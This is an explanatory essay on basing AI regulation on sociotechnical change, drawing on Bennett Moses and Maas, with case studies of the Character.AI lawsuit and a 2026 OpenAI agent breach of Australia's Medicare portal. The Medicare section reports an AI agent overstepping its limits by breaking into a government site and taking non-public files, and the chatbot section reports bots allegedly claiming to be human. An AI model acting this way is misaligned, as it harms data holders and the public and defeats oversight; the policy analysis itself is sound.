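# Basing AI regulation on sociotechnical change rather than on technologies

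## Why a new technology is not in itself a reason to regulate

Legal scholars use the concept of sociotechnical change to work out when and how law should respond to a new technology. The term covers changes in what people can make, do or be to one another that a technology and its social setting bring about together. A lawmaker who applies the concept to artificial intelligence (AI) starts by asking what people can do now that they could not do before, and whether the existing rules still deal with it sensibly, rather than how to regulate AI.

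The argument comes from Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), who developed it from the examples of railways, in vitro fertilisation and computers. Her *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) compared courts and parliaments as bodies for updating the law. In 2007, *Recurring Dilemmas* sorted the legal problems that new technologies bring into four types, and *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* defended the study of law and technological change against doubts that it was a distinct subject. She published an article in 2013 on the problems with making "technology" the object of regulation, and then developed the argument in an Oxford Handbook chapter, "Regulating in the Face of Sociotechnical Change". Ronald Leenes's textbook *Regulating the new* (2026), which restates the chapter's reasoning, dates the chapter to 2016,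 while UNSW's *Select Publications* dates it to 2017.

Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted to the University of Copenhagen in September 2020, and in the chapter *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021). He later rewrote the dissertation as a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, published in autumn 2025. In the chapter, he criticizes work on AI governance for being siloed. Technology-centric approaches take one AI application at a time and start from its technical features, while law-centric approaches start from an existing field of law and examine how AI disrupts it. Maas wants to supplement both approaches, not replace them.

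### Technology, regulation and what the railways changed

In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas names "technology" as the most misused word in technology law. Writers have used it for tools, factories and applied science, and some have stretched it to bureaucracy and to law itself. In both 2007 articles, Bennett Moses uses a definition from Donald Schön's 1967 book *Technology and Change*, which defines technology as any tool, technique, product, process or method of making "by which human capability is extended". She uses it to pick out the aspect of technology that matters to a lawyer, not to settle the word's general meaning.

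Nobody has to decide whether the law should allow something that is physically impossible. That question arises once a technology makes it possible.

The same reasoning explains what Bennett Moses leaves out of the definition of technology. A tax shelter also extends what somebody can do, but its inventor deliberately targets the law, whereas railway builders had other aims. And if regulation counted as a technology, a study of technology's effect on law would be circular. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* also excludes legal and social systems. Leenes uses a broader definition that includes language and law, but this difference has little effect on the argument about regulation.

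"Regulation" is nearly as hard to define. Leenes uses the legal scholar Karen Yeung's definition of it as a sustained and focused attempt to produce some outcome in a sphere of social activity, according to defined standards or purposes, to address a collective problem. The last condition excludes a parent coaxing a child to eat vegetables. The definition does not require a state or a statute, so a platform's moderation system or a speed hump can count as regulation. Deciding against a new statute therefore does not always mean leaving a problem unregulated.

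Sociotechnical change is easiest to see in an old case. Richard Trevithick ran the first steam locomotive on rails in Wales in 1804. An engineer could describe that machine completely without mentioning anything that would concern a legislature. The legal difficulties came from what people could now do, and Bennett Moses gives examples. Companies had a reason to lay track across other people's land. Running a network became a new kind of business that needed a great deal of capital and central organisation. Passengers and goods moved quickly overland, though only along fixed routes, and trains collided with pedestrians, vehicles, employees and animals.

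Leenes, who follows Braden Allenby's account of railways as technology systems, looks beyond the train to the wider changes railways involved. American trains needed a shared clock, but Buffalo at one point kept three different times and Pittsburgh six. Coordinating trains over long distances required the telegraph. Industrial monopolies in sugar, tobacco and oil used the freight network to grow to national scale. Prussia used its railways to move 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the front against Austria. It could do so partly because a state fund had paid for lines that made no commercial sense but suited the army. America and Prussia ran much the same locomotive, but the changes differed because the owners, funding and purposes differed. A regulator who looked only at the locomotive would have missed most of these changes.

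### The argument, step by step

In 1893 the US Congress passed a railway safety act because railways were dangerous. Congress would have had the same reason to act if some activity with horses had posed the same danger to the same number of people. Bennett Moses makes roughly this argument in general terms in the Handbook chapter.

In Leenes's restatement, she begins with harm. Technology does cause harm, from nuclear detonations to a factory that pollutes the local air, and that can be a good reason for rules. But people also want protection from violence, viruses and the methane that cattle emit, none of which comes from a machine. Some technologies, such as vaccines, reduce harm. So the presence of technology is a poor guide to where harm occurs, and the case for a rule depends on the harm.

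Risk is not a reason to single out new technologies for regulation either, since natural activities carry risks too. Sorting risks by whether they come from nature, society or machines seldom helps; climate change, for example, comes from all three. Nor is public anxiety a reason to single out technology. On this account, people mostly fear the uncertainty around something untested rather than technology as such, since they do not fear familiar technologies like washing machines.

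The other accepted grounds for regulation are market failure, threats to rights, injustice, and the wish for social solidarity or democratic control. Each can justify a rule whether or not a technology is involved, but the presence of a technology is not itself a ground for regulation.

The chapter explains why new technologies so often lead to new law by distinguishing between justifying regulation and justifying a *change* in regulation. The fact that something is a technology does not help justify regulating it, but when justifying a change, Bennett Moses writes, "the tendency of technology to evolve is crucial". Until a practice becomes possible, a legislature does not have to choose whether to permit, enable, encourage, discourage or prohibit it. Once it is possible, somebody has to choose, even if the choice is to do nothing.

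New technology also exposes rules that lawmakers wrote for earlier conditions. Bennett Moses's 2007 defence of the subject gives two more examples from the railways. The law generally obliged carriers to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which a man with a cart could do but a railway could not. Property law also assumed that a right to cross a neighbour's land was personal to its holder, and did not pass on with the land, unless the holder owned property nearby. That assumption was reasonable for farmers but made little sense for a railway company, which might own nothing in the district except its track. These rules no longer fit because their assumptions about how goods travel and who crosses land had stopped being true, not because they were badly drafted.

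In the passage that Leenes quotes, Bennett Moses asks "how existing legal and regulatory frameworks ought to change" when there are rapid changes in the things people create, the activities they can and do carry out, and the sociotechnical networks they assemble, rather than how to regulate a particular technology. She calls this "adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change". She takes it for granted that some law already exists. She had made the point in 2003 with an example: killing someone is murder, whether it is done with bare hands or with a newly designed device. She wrote then that most technological developments do not require the law to catch up.

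Few people would say outright that a new technology is in itself a reason to regulate, but many reason as if it were. Bennett Moses repeats a story from the legal scholar James Boyle, whom journalists used to call for the "Internet angle" on ordinary crimes, such as a murder in which the killer had lured the victim by email. Nobody would have asked him for a "telephone angle" if the killer had phoned instead. Leenes describes an almost automatic call for new rules whenever a technology appears, and observes that it often comes from the industry itself. In 2016 the head of Google's self-driving car programme urged Congress to set a single national framework, and ride-hailing firms such as Uber lobbied for their own statutes, in Leenes's view because they expected the rules to favour them. Lawmakers who accept newness as a sufficient reason to regulate are easy for such companies to win over.

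Maas finds the same habit in the debate on AI. As Rayón-Viña (2026) summarises the point in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, people who start from the novelty of the algorithm overestimate how exceptional it is and underestimate its continuity with familiar problems such as market power, inequality and industry capture of regulators. Another review of the book, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), approves of Maas's restraint. According to the review, AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall within somebody's jurisdiction, unlike space travel, which opened territory where there had been no law.

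This argument concerns only the reasons for a rule, so it doesn't settle what the rule should name. A legislature that wants only to prevent harm might still find that the most workable way to do so is to write a rule about a particular kind of machine.

### Why technological change still deserves separate study

If technology is irrelevant as a justification for regulation, there may seem to be no reason to treat technology regulation as a separate subject, since law also has to adjust to wars, migrations, new beliefs and new habits. Leenes partly accepts this. His model of the regulatory process begins with a box marked "new technology", and a note under the diagram adds "or anything, really". The American judge Frank Easterbrook raised a similar worry earlier when he compared the law of cyberspace to "the law of the horse", meaning a collection of cases that all involve horses but have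 no common principle.

Bennett Moses answered both objections in 2007. The first was that technologies are too unlike one another to be studied together. She argued that railways and in vitro fertilisation, which have almost nothing in common technically, created legal problems for similar reasons, so experience with one can inform decisions about the other. She also gave several reasons for treating technology separately, in response to the objection that she should study social change in general.

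Lawmakers can establish present facts more easily than they can predict inventions. A legislature can hold hearings and commission reports, and people blame it when it gets the facts wrong. Attempts to predict inventions mostly fail, and people blame lawmakers only for reacting slowly afterwards. Technology also tends to change faster than social habits, which usually shift gradually and often meet a counter-trend, so changes in habits rarely surprise lawmakers.

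Legal problems arise for the earliest users of a technology, long before society has got used to it. For example, the first case about harm to an embryo outside the body arose from events in 1973, about five years before the first birth of a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

The last ground concerns the kind of reason that reformers give. Those who repealed racially discriminatory laws said the laws had always been wrong, not that they had once been good and had become outdated. Nobody gives that reason for railway law, because a statute on trains would have been pointless before there were tracks and became sensible once they were laid.

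This last reason seems the strongest because it identifies a difference in the logic of reform, whereas speed and foresight are only differences of degree. Bennett Moses concedes that war and disease can arrive as suddenly as any invention, and replies only that they raise "very different (and quite specific) legal issues". But the same could be said of the railway and the embryo.

A further difficulty is that the vocabulary has broadened since 2007. The 2007 articles deal with new *capabilities*. *Recurring Dilemmas* expressly excludes cases where many small improvements add up to an economic or social upheaval, and considers only technologies that prompt legal change "by their very existence". The later question is much wider, since it also covers the activities people actually perform and the networks they assemble. That suits AI better, because much of what worries legislators is that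 things somebody could already do, such as forgery, are becoming cheaper and more widespread. But the 2007 defence does not fully cover this wider question. As the notion of sociotechnical change widens, it also comes closer to social change in general, and to Leenes's "or anything, really".

### Acting early, and another meaning of "sociotechnical"

The potential for harm is enough to justify regulation, and Bennett Moses does not say that lawmakers should wait until harm occurs. Some harm is irreversible, which is why, as Leenes notes, states ban human reproductive cloning and police certain classes of weapon by treaty. Bennett Moses also uses cloning as an example of an activity that law may need to control well before society accepts it, if it ever does. She thinks that knowing how technologies usually disrupt legal rules can help reformers set an agenda while a technology is still young.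 But she allows that legislatures move slowly and that an early statute may fit badly by the time the technology has settled, so the right time to act depends on the case.

That openness separates her from stronger sceptics. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also objects to legislating reflexively for each new invention, and sees the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws entrench incumbents, suppress experiment and replace long-standing principles with brittle special rules, so the future needs protection from the law. Bennett Moses could accept much of this as an account of the past, but her question does not presuppose an answer, and answering it can lead to a ban.

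The word "sociotechnical" causes a different confusion, because a broader school of AI policy uses it too. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) recommends that policymakers consider the bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power around an AI system. On this view, those surroundings are part of the system, and policy goes wrong when it addresses only the software. Bennett Moses would probably agree, since the railway example depends on the same idea, but she asks a narrower, legal question. Suppose a hospital buys software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. An analyst in the broader tradition would study the nurses who work around the software, the managers who bought it and the patients it serves badly, and would have good reason to do so even if nothing about the arrangement were new. Bennett Moses would ask what the hospital can now do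 that it could not do before, and whether the rules on negligence, discrimination and medical devices, which were written with human triage in mind, still work.

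## Deciding whether a change calls for new law

Bennett Moses's articles imply an order for the analysis, though she never set it out as a numbered method. An analyst first describes what people can do that they couldn't do before, then lists the law that already applies to it, and only then looks for problems.

In *Understanding Legal Responses to Technological Change* (2005), Bennett Moses described what became possible with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus. Infertile couples could have a child genetically their own. Clinics could sell IVF, with varying skill and care. People could test an embryo, freeze it for years or destroy it. One woman could carry a child from another woman's egg, and a child conceived in one generation could be born in the next.

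Some existing law usually applies to a change. Bennett Moses retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's story of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt he could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law about churns. A Massachusetts court reasoned better in 2001, when it relied on earlier cases about telegrams to decide that a name typed at the end of an email was a signature.

### Four problems, and IVF as the example

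The analyst then uses both lists to look for four problems: a need for special rules, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that now cover too much or too little, and rules that are no longer justified.

IVF immediately raised the need for special rules. The Catholic Church condemned IVF altogether, some feminist groups argued that it took power away from women, and some doctors thought it an unethical experiment on the future child. Campaigns for a ban failed in Britain, Australia and the United States, where acceptance of IVF rose from 60% in 1978 to 75% in 1994. There was still a case for regulation, both to protect patients and children and to reassure the public. Special rules can also promote a technology, as when some governments required health insurers to cover IVF.

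*Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee divorce case, shows this uncertainty. Mary Sue Davis wanted to attempt a pregnancy with the couple's frozen embryos, and her former husband objected. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave her custody. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the two parties' interests instead. Even the word "mother" became ambiguous, because the woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth could now be different people. Drafters can reduce ordinary vagueness, for example by defining "vehicle" to include bicycles, but they can't provide for a situation that nobody has imagined, so somebody has to clarify the rule afterwards.

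Theft law covered too little. Bennett Moses reports that most jurisdictions had no criminal penalty for "stealing" an embryo, because the law could not treat it as property with a fixed value. Adultery law arguably covered too much, since at least one court held that a woman had committed adultery by conceiving with the sperm of a man who was not her husband. The remedy in such cases is to change what the rule covers.

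Bennett Moses does not say which of the four problems each of her IVF examples illustrates, and the adultery case could also be an example of a rule that has lost its justification, if the rule assumed that a woman could conceive by another man only through sex. Paternity law offers a clearer example. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. This avoided speculation when nobody could test paternity. Blood tests removed that justification, and in 1980 the state changed the rule to admit them. A legislator who finds such a rule should repeal it or find a new reason for it, such as protecting the child's place in the family.

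Most new technology raises none of the four problems. Electric can openers required no change in the law, and traffic rules written before electric car windows still apply to cars that have them. Bennett Moses calls the legal problems that do arise "relatively rare and quite specific". An analyst can therefore use the questions properly and conclude that no new law is needed.

### What the four questions can miss

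An analyst who checks each rule against the new conduct can still overlook the loss of a protection that was never written into any rule. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, explains how, using the "imagined regulatory scene," a concept she borrows from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. It means the typical situation people have in mind when they make or interpret a rule.

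Her example is photography. The law on cameras rests on the assumption that a photographer stands close enough for the subject to notice and shame them, and that a fence can block the view. A camera on a drone puts the photographer out of reach and lets them film over the fence, and it is cheap enough for many people to use. The wording of the law may cover drones without difficulty, but the people being photographed have lost much of what protected them. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a legal right to privacy in 1890 after a similar change. The law had hardly needed one before, because drawing a person from memory took time and skill, and there was little market for the result. Cheap cameras then made pictures easier to produce, and gossip newspapers created a market for them.

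Bennett Moses could classify these cases as ones that need new rules or ones where existing rules cover too little. Kaminski adds a way to find them, which is to ask what the old arrangement relied on that nobody wrote down. She concedes that this question can have a conservative bias, since it may assume the past balance was perfect. People also imagine different scenes when they consider it. And if the law already tolerated helicopters with cameras, its defenders can ask why drones should be different. An upset balance is a reason to reconsider a rule, though the rule may still end up unchanged.

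Crootof and Ard instead sort the difficulties into three kinds of uncertainty. "Application uncertainty" is doubt about whether and how existing law applies, including gaps and overlaps. "Normative uncertainty" arises when the law arguably no longer achieves its aims, or when the aims themselves have shifted. Most of Bennett Moses's list fits under these two headings. They add "institutional uncertainty", which is doubt about who has the authority, competence and legitimacy to decide. For example, a legislator may know which rule is unclear but not whether a court, an agency or the legislature should clarify it.

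Crootof and Ard then ask the decision-maker to choose between a permissive and a precautionary approach before deciding whether to extend existing law by analogy, create new law, or reassess the regulatory regime. They think lawmakers often skip the choice of approach, or make it without noticing, although it determines who has to campaign for a change if the first decision turns out badly.

### Companion chatbots and minors

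A companion chatbot is a program that holds a continuing, human-like conversation in the role of a friend, partner or fictional character. Megan Garcia sued the company behind one such chatbot, Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life in February 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which of her claims could go forward. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order is a guide to the law but does not establish what happened.

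According to those allegations, a company could now offer a child a romantic partner who was always available, free or for $9.99 a month. The characters imitated stuttering and typing, many insisted that they were real people, and some presented themselves as therapists. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and over. Children had talked to strangers online before, but those strangers were people at keyboards. Now one company could give sustained, intimate attention to any number of children at once.

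Many existing laws already applied. Garcia sued for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, unjust enrichment, and violations of Florida's statutes on deceptive trade practices and online sexual exhibition to children. The court allowed all of these claims to proceed and dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

**Is there a need for special rules?** Negligence law can make a company pay for an unreasonable risk, but it does not specify in advance what the company must display or when it must interrupt a conversation. Legislators who want specific precautions have to write them into law. California did so in SB 243, which was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's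 social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue. But the extra duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, and one of Garcia's complaints was that Character.AI did not check. A legislator who shares that concern would have to require operators to find out users' ages.

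**Is the application of existing law uncertain?** The main dispute here was whether the app was a product, since strict product liability applies only to products. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas and expressions as products, and had split over whether social media platforms were products. The Florida court held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Missing age checks and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content counted as design issues. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets the decision as extending the design-centred analysis that courts had applied to social media to AI chatbots.

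The line between a chatbot's design and its expressions may be hard to maintain. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which could be said of almost anything a chatbot produces. Training a model to talk like a lover is a design decision, and that training also produces the expressions. A state legislature could settle this part of the uncertainty by declaring that companion chatbots are products for liability purposes, or it could leave the appeal courts to draw the line.

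The court could not settle the constitutional question. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The court accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects in its overview of the case that this analysis was cursory, given that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Until the question is settled, a legislator has reason to prefer requiring age checks and crisis procedures to regulating what a chatbot character may say.

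**Do existing rules cover too much or too little?** The dismissed claim, for infliction of emotional distress, is the best candidate for a rule that covers too little. Under the Florida cases that the district court followed, the claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be aimed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Setzer's conversations took place entirely on his devices, and his mother knew nothing about them. A legislator could extend the claim to abuse that happens entirely through a device. But telephones and text messages made such abuse possible long ago, so Kaminski's sceptic would ask why chatbots should prompt the change.

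The statute on sexual exhibition is a better candidate for amendment. It applies to a person who intentionally simulates sexual activity live online when the viewer is under sixteen. The court let the claim under it proceed after both sides offered little more than assertions about whether written role-play counts. If legislators want the statute to cover a company whose software writes the role-play, they should amend it to say so, because a criminal prohibition ought to be clear before anybody has to obey it.

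**Has any rule lost its justification?** Probably none has. The reluctance to treat ideas as products still makes sense for novels and films. Age ratings are more doubtful, because they assume that somebody can inspect the content beforehand, and a chatbot composes its content during the conversation. That is a reason to distrust a chatbot's age rating, but there is no statute to repeal.

Kaminski's question, unlike the other four, brings out the practical limits that once made a law less necessary. The law had little need to limit how many hours a stranger could spend in intimate conversation with a child, because few strangers had the time and other adults might notice. According to the complaint, Setzer's therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for his problems. A legislator persuaded by this might consider how long conversations last and what parents can see, as well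 as what is said.

### Whether general law should be the default

Dickinson would start from a presumption against a statute like SB 243. He argues that general law on harm, fraud, contract and crime is usually enough, and that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

His best reason is that regulators have to guess where a technology is going and cannot gather the scattered, changing information that a good detailed rule would need. They may set rules before anyone understands the problems. A general duty not to create unreasonable risks does not require such a forecast, because a judge applies it to events that have already happened.

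He also expects large companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and small companies to be hurt most by those rules. He cites Mississippi's age-verification law for social media. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. The example is relevant to chatbots because an age-check requirement is the most obvious addition to the Californian statute. Finally, procedural burdens make agencies slow to revise their rules, so a detailed rule may outlast the technology it describes.

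*Garcia* gives this position some support. The court found a duty of care by applying a 1992 Florida decision, under which a duty arises when someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk to others. AI Laws concludes in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability in the U.S.* that existing frameworks are flexible enough to address AI harms without new doctrines. Bennett Moses argued in 2005 that the reflex to legislate may be wrong, and that it is sometimes better to wait and see how other mechanisms perform.

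The usual reply is that courts act slowly, case by case, and after the harm has happened. Fifteen months after Setzer's death, the court had decided only that his mother's suit could continue. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. The case therefore produced no verdict on whether the app was defective, and other companies learned little about what they had to do.

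General law may also be harsher than Dickinson's "defense of doing less" suggests. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how this kind of litigation could end either with early wins that give plaintiffs false hope or with a wave of suits that wipes out the AI industry. A company might reasonably prefer a statute that lists its duties to that much uncertainty.

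Sometimes old general law is the obstacle. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that railway workers assumed the risks of their jobs, partly to keep them careful. Power brakes and automatic couplers later made the companies better able than workers to prevent accidents, but the doctrine gave the companies little reason to buy the equipment. Bennett Moses reports that of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. Half a century of court decisions had not corrected this. The railway safety act of 1893 then required such equipment and took the defence away from employers who did not install it.

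Dickinson's argument about interest groups also applies when no law is passed, because organised companies can block a new statute as well as influence what it says. The people a product harms are usually scattered and poorly funded. Crootof and Ard base the choice of default partly on this imbalance, since a permissive approach leaves the people harmed to campaign for a correction, while a precautionary one leaves that to the companies that profit.

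The presumption for general law seems strongest where the open question is who should pay for a harm that money can repair, and where nobody yet knows which precautions work. It is much weaker where the harm is a child's death and the precaution is as simple as referring a suicidal user to a crisis line. A duty to verify every user's age falls between these cases because it would close a real gap but impose real costs on small services.

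## Identifying what kind of problem the change creates

Bennett Moses's four questions help an analyst find faults in the law, but they are less useful for identifying the problems the law has to address. One gap in the law might let a fraudster go unpunished, while another lets a company sell an untested machine. The rules cover too little in both cases, but the remedies are different. Maas's *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* therefore distinguishes six "problem logics", types of governance problem that recur across many uses of AI and each call for a different kind of response.

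### What specialists can miss

Maas thinks that people who study one AI application, or one field of law, tend to miss what their problem has in common with others. Liu, Maas and colleagues give two examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*.

Deepfakes are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in pornography made without the subject's consent, and California and China introduced bans that autumn. Liu and colleagues think this focus on a single technique led people to misjudge it. Ordinary editing could already produce "cheap fakes", so deepfakes were less new than they seemed. Propagandists might also get more use out of machine-written text, which a ban on fake video does not cover. The narrow focus also made technical fixes look attractive, although software that detects fake video works only until the fakes improve.

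The other example is autonomous weapons, which lawyers discuss under the international law of armed conflict. The main questions include who is liable for harm, how one accident can set off others, and whether the machine is an actor or an object. Self-driving cars raise the same questions, but lawyers discuss them under road traffic law. Each group of lawyers may find an answer that the other never hears about. Liu and colleagues add that when regulators work through problems one at a time, publicity tends to determine which one they take up next.

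Maas wants to complement this specialised work and relies heavily on it, because analysts still need experts who know why detection software fails or what the law of armed conflict already forbids.

He claims four uses for his approach: triage, or deciding which changes deserve regulators' limited attention; tailoring the response to the problem; timing and responsiveness, or deciding when to act and how readily to revise a rule; and designing AI policy. Simon Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* mentions triage first among the approach's benefits, because it directs attention to the most socially disruptive technologies. For deepfakes, triage might put phone fraud with cloned voices ahead of a fake speech that few people believe.

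### Four layers of AI

Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* treats sociotechnical change as one of three kinds of change that AI governance has to cope with, along with changes in international law and in the politics of AI institutions. The book is about international governance, but Maas says many of its insights also apply to domestic law.

As Rayón-Viña describes it, the book divides AI into a "sociotechnical stack" of four layers. Techniques are the algorithms and methods that make machine decisions faster and more accurate. Capabilities are the functions these techniques produce, which can complement or replace human performance. Applications are the uses of those capabilities in particular fields. Sociotechnical impacts are the resulting changes in how people behave, how they relate to one another and who has power.

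Voice cloning shows how the layers differ. The technique is a model trained on recorded speech, and the capability is speaking convincingly as a particular person. Applications include dubbing a film, giving a voice back to a patient who can no longer speak, and impersonating a grandchild on the phone to ask for bail money. One impact is that families can no longer be sure that a familiar voice on the phone is real. An official who examined only the technique would learn little about whether to regulate, because patients and fraudsters use the same technique.

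This helps explain why Maas, as Chesterman reports, is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, which often have both civilian and military uses and do not correspond neatly to particular harms. For advanced AI, Maas proposes a focus on capabilities instead. This is consistent with a theory about impacts, because the impact is lawmakers' reason for making a rule, but the rule can target another layer if it works better there.

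### The six problem logics

According to Rayón-Viña, the book's six logics concern ethics, security, physical safety, structural change, common benefits and the disruption of governance. An analyst could define and use them as follows.

An ethical challenge arises when an AI system conflicts with people's rights or values, even if it works as its makers intended and nobody is attacking it. For example, an employer might use software that rejects applicants with gaps in their careers, which would exclude more mothers than fathers. A legislature can ban such a use, or allow it and require audits, explanations and a way to appeal. It may not need a new law. Chesterman thinks regulators can uphold norms against bias by making sure existing human rights and product liability laws apply to AI.

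A security threat involves someone who means harm. That person may use AI as a weapon, as the caller with the cloned voice did, or attack an AI system, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read. Governments can respond by punishing attackers, keeping dangerous tools from them and making targets harder to attack.

A safety risk arises when a system causes harm that nobody intended, because its makers failed to predict or control what it would do. For example, a self-driving car might mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. Since there is no malice to punish, the usual response is testing, human supervision, a way to stop the machine, and liability that gives the maker a reason to take care. The word "physical" in Rayón-Viña's list would exclude a program that goes out of control inside a computer network. It seems better to include such programs, since the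 remedies are much the same whether or not the damage is physical.

AI can also change people's incentives, or their power over one another, even if every system works properly and nobody misuses one. Suppose two armies each expect the other to let machines choose targets, because machines are faster. Each then has a reason to hand over decisions that both would prefer to leave to people. A rule that binds only one side does little about such a structural shift, so the response has to cover all the competitors, perhaps through a treaty. If the concern is that a few companies dominate a market, competition law may be the better tool.

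Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had earlier divided AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure, which correspond to safety, security and structure. Liu and colleagues cite this division. Maas's list is longer and includes something that is not a risk.

In the category of common benefits, the problem is that nobody has enough reason to provide some good that AI could do. A program that diagnoses a disease found mainly in poor countries might save many lives but never make a profit. Governments can pay for such programs, share data or agree on who gets access. Chesterman mentions other potential benefits that Maas surveys, such as monitoring compliance with arms control, human rights and environmental law.

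Governance disruption is a change that AI causes in the law itself or in the work of governing. Rayón-Viña describes three forms. AI may expose gaps that force the law to develop. For instance, maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which creates a problem for builders of crewless ships. AI may also displace established legal practices by automating them, as when a tribunal lets software decide routine claims. And it may help destroy a body of rules, if governments cannot agree on how to adapt them or if people use AI to undermine trust in elections and international institutions. Depending on the form, the response may be to amend a definition, preserve a right of appeal to a human, or defend the institution under attack. These forms partly overlap with Bennett Moses's four types of legal problem, so an analyst who has already asked her questions will have found some of these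 disruptions.

Tomic and Stimac (2025) instead break an AI product down into its decision models, data and interface, and identify nine issues within these components for regulators to examine. This approach might be easier for an inspector assessing a single product. But the inspector could examine every component of a targeting system and still miss an arms race between two armies.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

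In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program that chooses its own series of actions to pursue a task. This one was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*). It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response (Coker, 2026).

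Officials who class this as a security threat will treat it much like a burglary, repairing the portal at public expense and looking for somebody to prosecute. But if the user only wanted health research and nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in, there may be no suitable defendant. Widening the offence to cover such cases risks criminalizing ordinary behaviour. Chesterman's example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse.

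If the problem is a safety failure, the company that built the agent or the organisation that ran it has to do most of the work. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists precautions that the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, recommends to organisations that adopt AI agents. They include requiring human approval for high-impact actions, monitoring the agent continuously, keeping logs, isolating the agent, and giving it more autonomy only as confidence in it grows. The people who ran the Medicare portal had not adopted this agent, so they could not make it wait for approval. A safety rule would therefore have to bind OpenAI or whoever set the agent its task.

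Whether the breach was also an ethical challenge depends on the contents of the non-public files. If the files identified patients, the government would have good reason to notify them, even if nobody ever used the information. If the files contained only unfinished tables, privacy would be a weak argument for a new rule.

The long silence afterwards looks more like governance disruption, because the government had to rely on a private company to find out what had happened on its own website. The natural remedy is a legal deadline for reporting such incidents, and records that let officials trace an agent to the person or company responsible. Chesterman recommends minimal transparency rules to make that tracing possible. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too, so the law might also have to specify which officials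 must act on a report, and how soon.

The incident can be read structurally, as a result of pressures on the company. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, an expert commenting on another incident with an OpenAI agent says that "the real story is economics, geopolitics and governance", and points to OpenAI's possible stock-market listing and competition from the Chinese company Moonshot. If such pressures lead companies to release agents they cannot yet control, Australia can do little alone and would need an agreement with other countries.

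The public could also benefit from the agent's work, since it was doing health research and some of the files were public. The government could give agents an authorised way to collect public statistics. A ban on agents might also prevent breaches, but it would end that research.

When several logics apply, Rayón-Viña suggests that the regulator ask which one prevails. In the Medicare case, it helps to first separate the breach, which was mainly a safety failure, from the months of silence, which were a governance failure. Officials have reason to adopt both a reporting deadline and human approval of the agent's actions, because the deadline would not have stopped the agent and the approval would not have informed the government afterwards.

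Sometimes the remedies conflict. If OpenAI publishes a detailed report, outsiders can check its account, but attackers may learn how to repeat the break-in. Officials could require an immediate confidential report and publish the details after the repair. They also shouldn't set their priorities only by the damage from this one breach, because a company can run many copies of the same agent, and all of them may have the same fault.

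### Expertise, politics and unforeseen problems

Rayón-Viña objects that many public administrations lack the analytical ability and the coordination between departments that Maas's approach requires, especially where specialists are scarce and political pressure is strong. Maas suggests that "epistemic communities", networks of people with recognised expertise, could help, but Rayón-Viña finds little detail in the book on how governments would build this expertise, or who would fund and oversee the experts.

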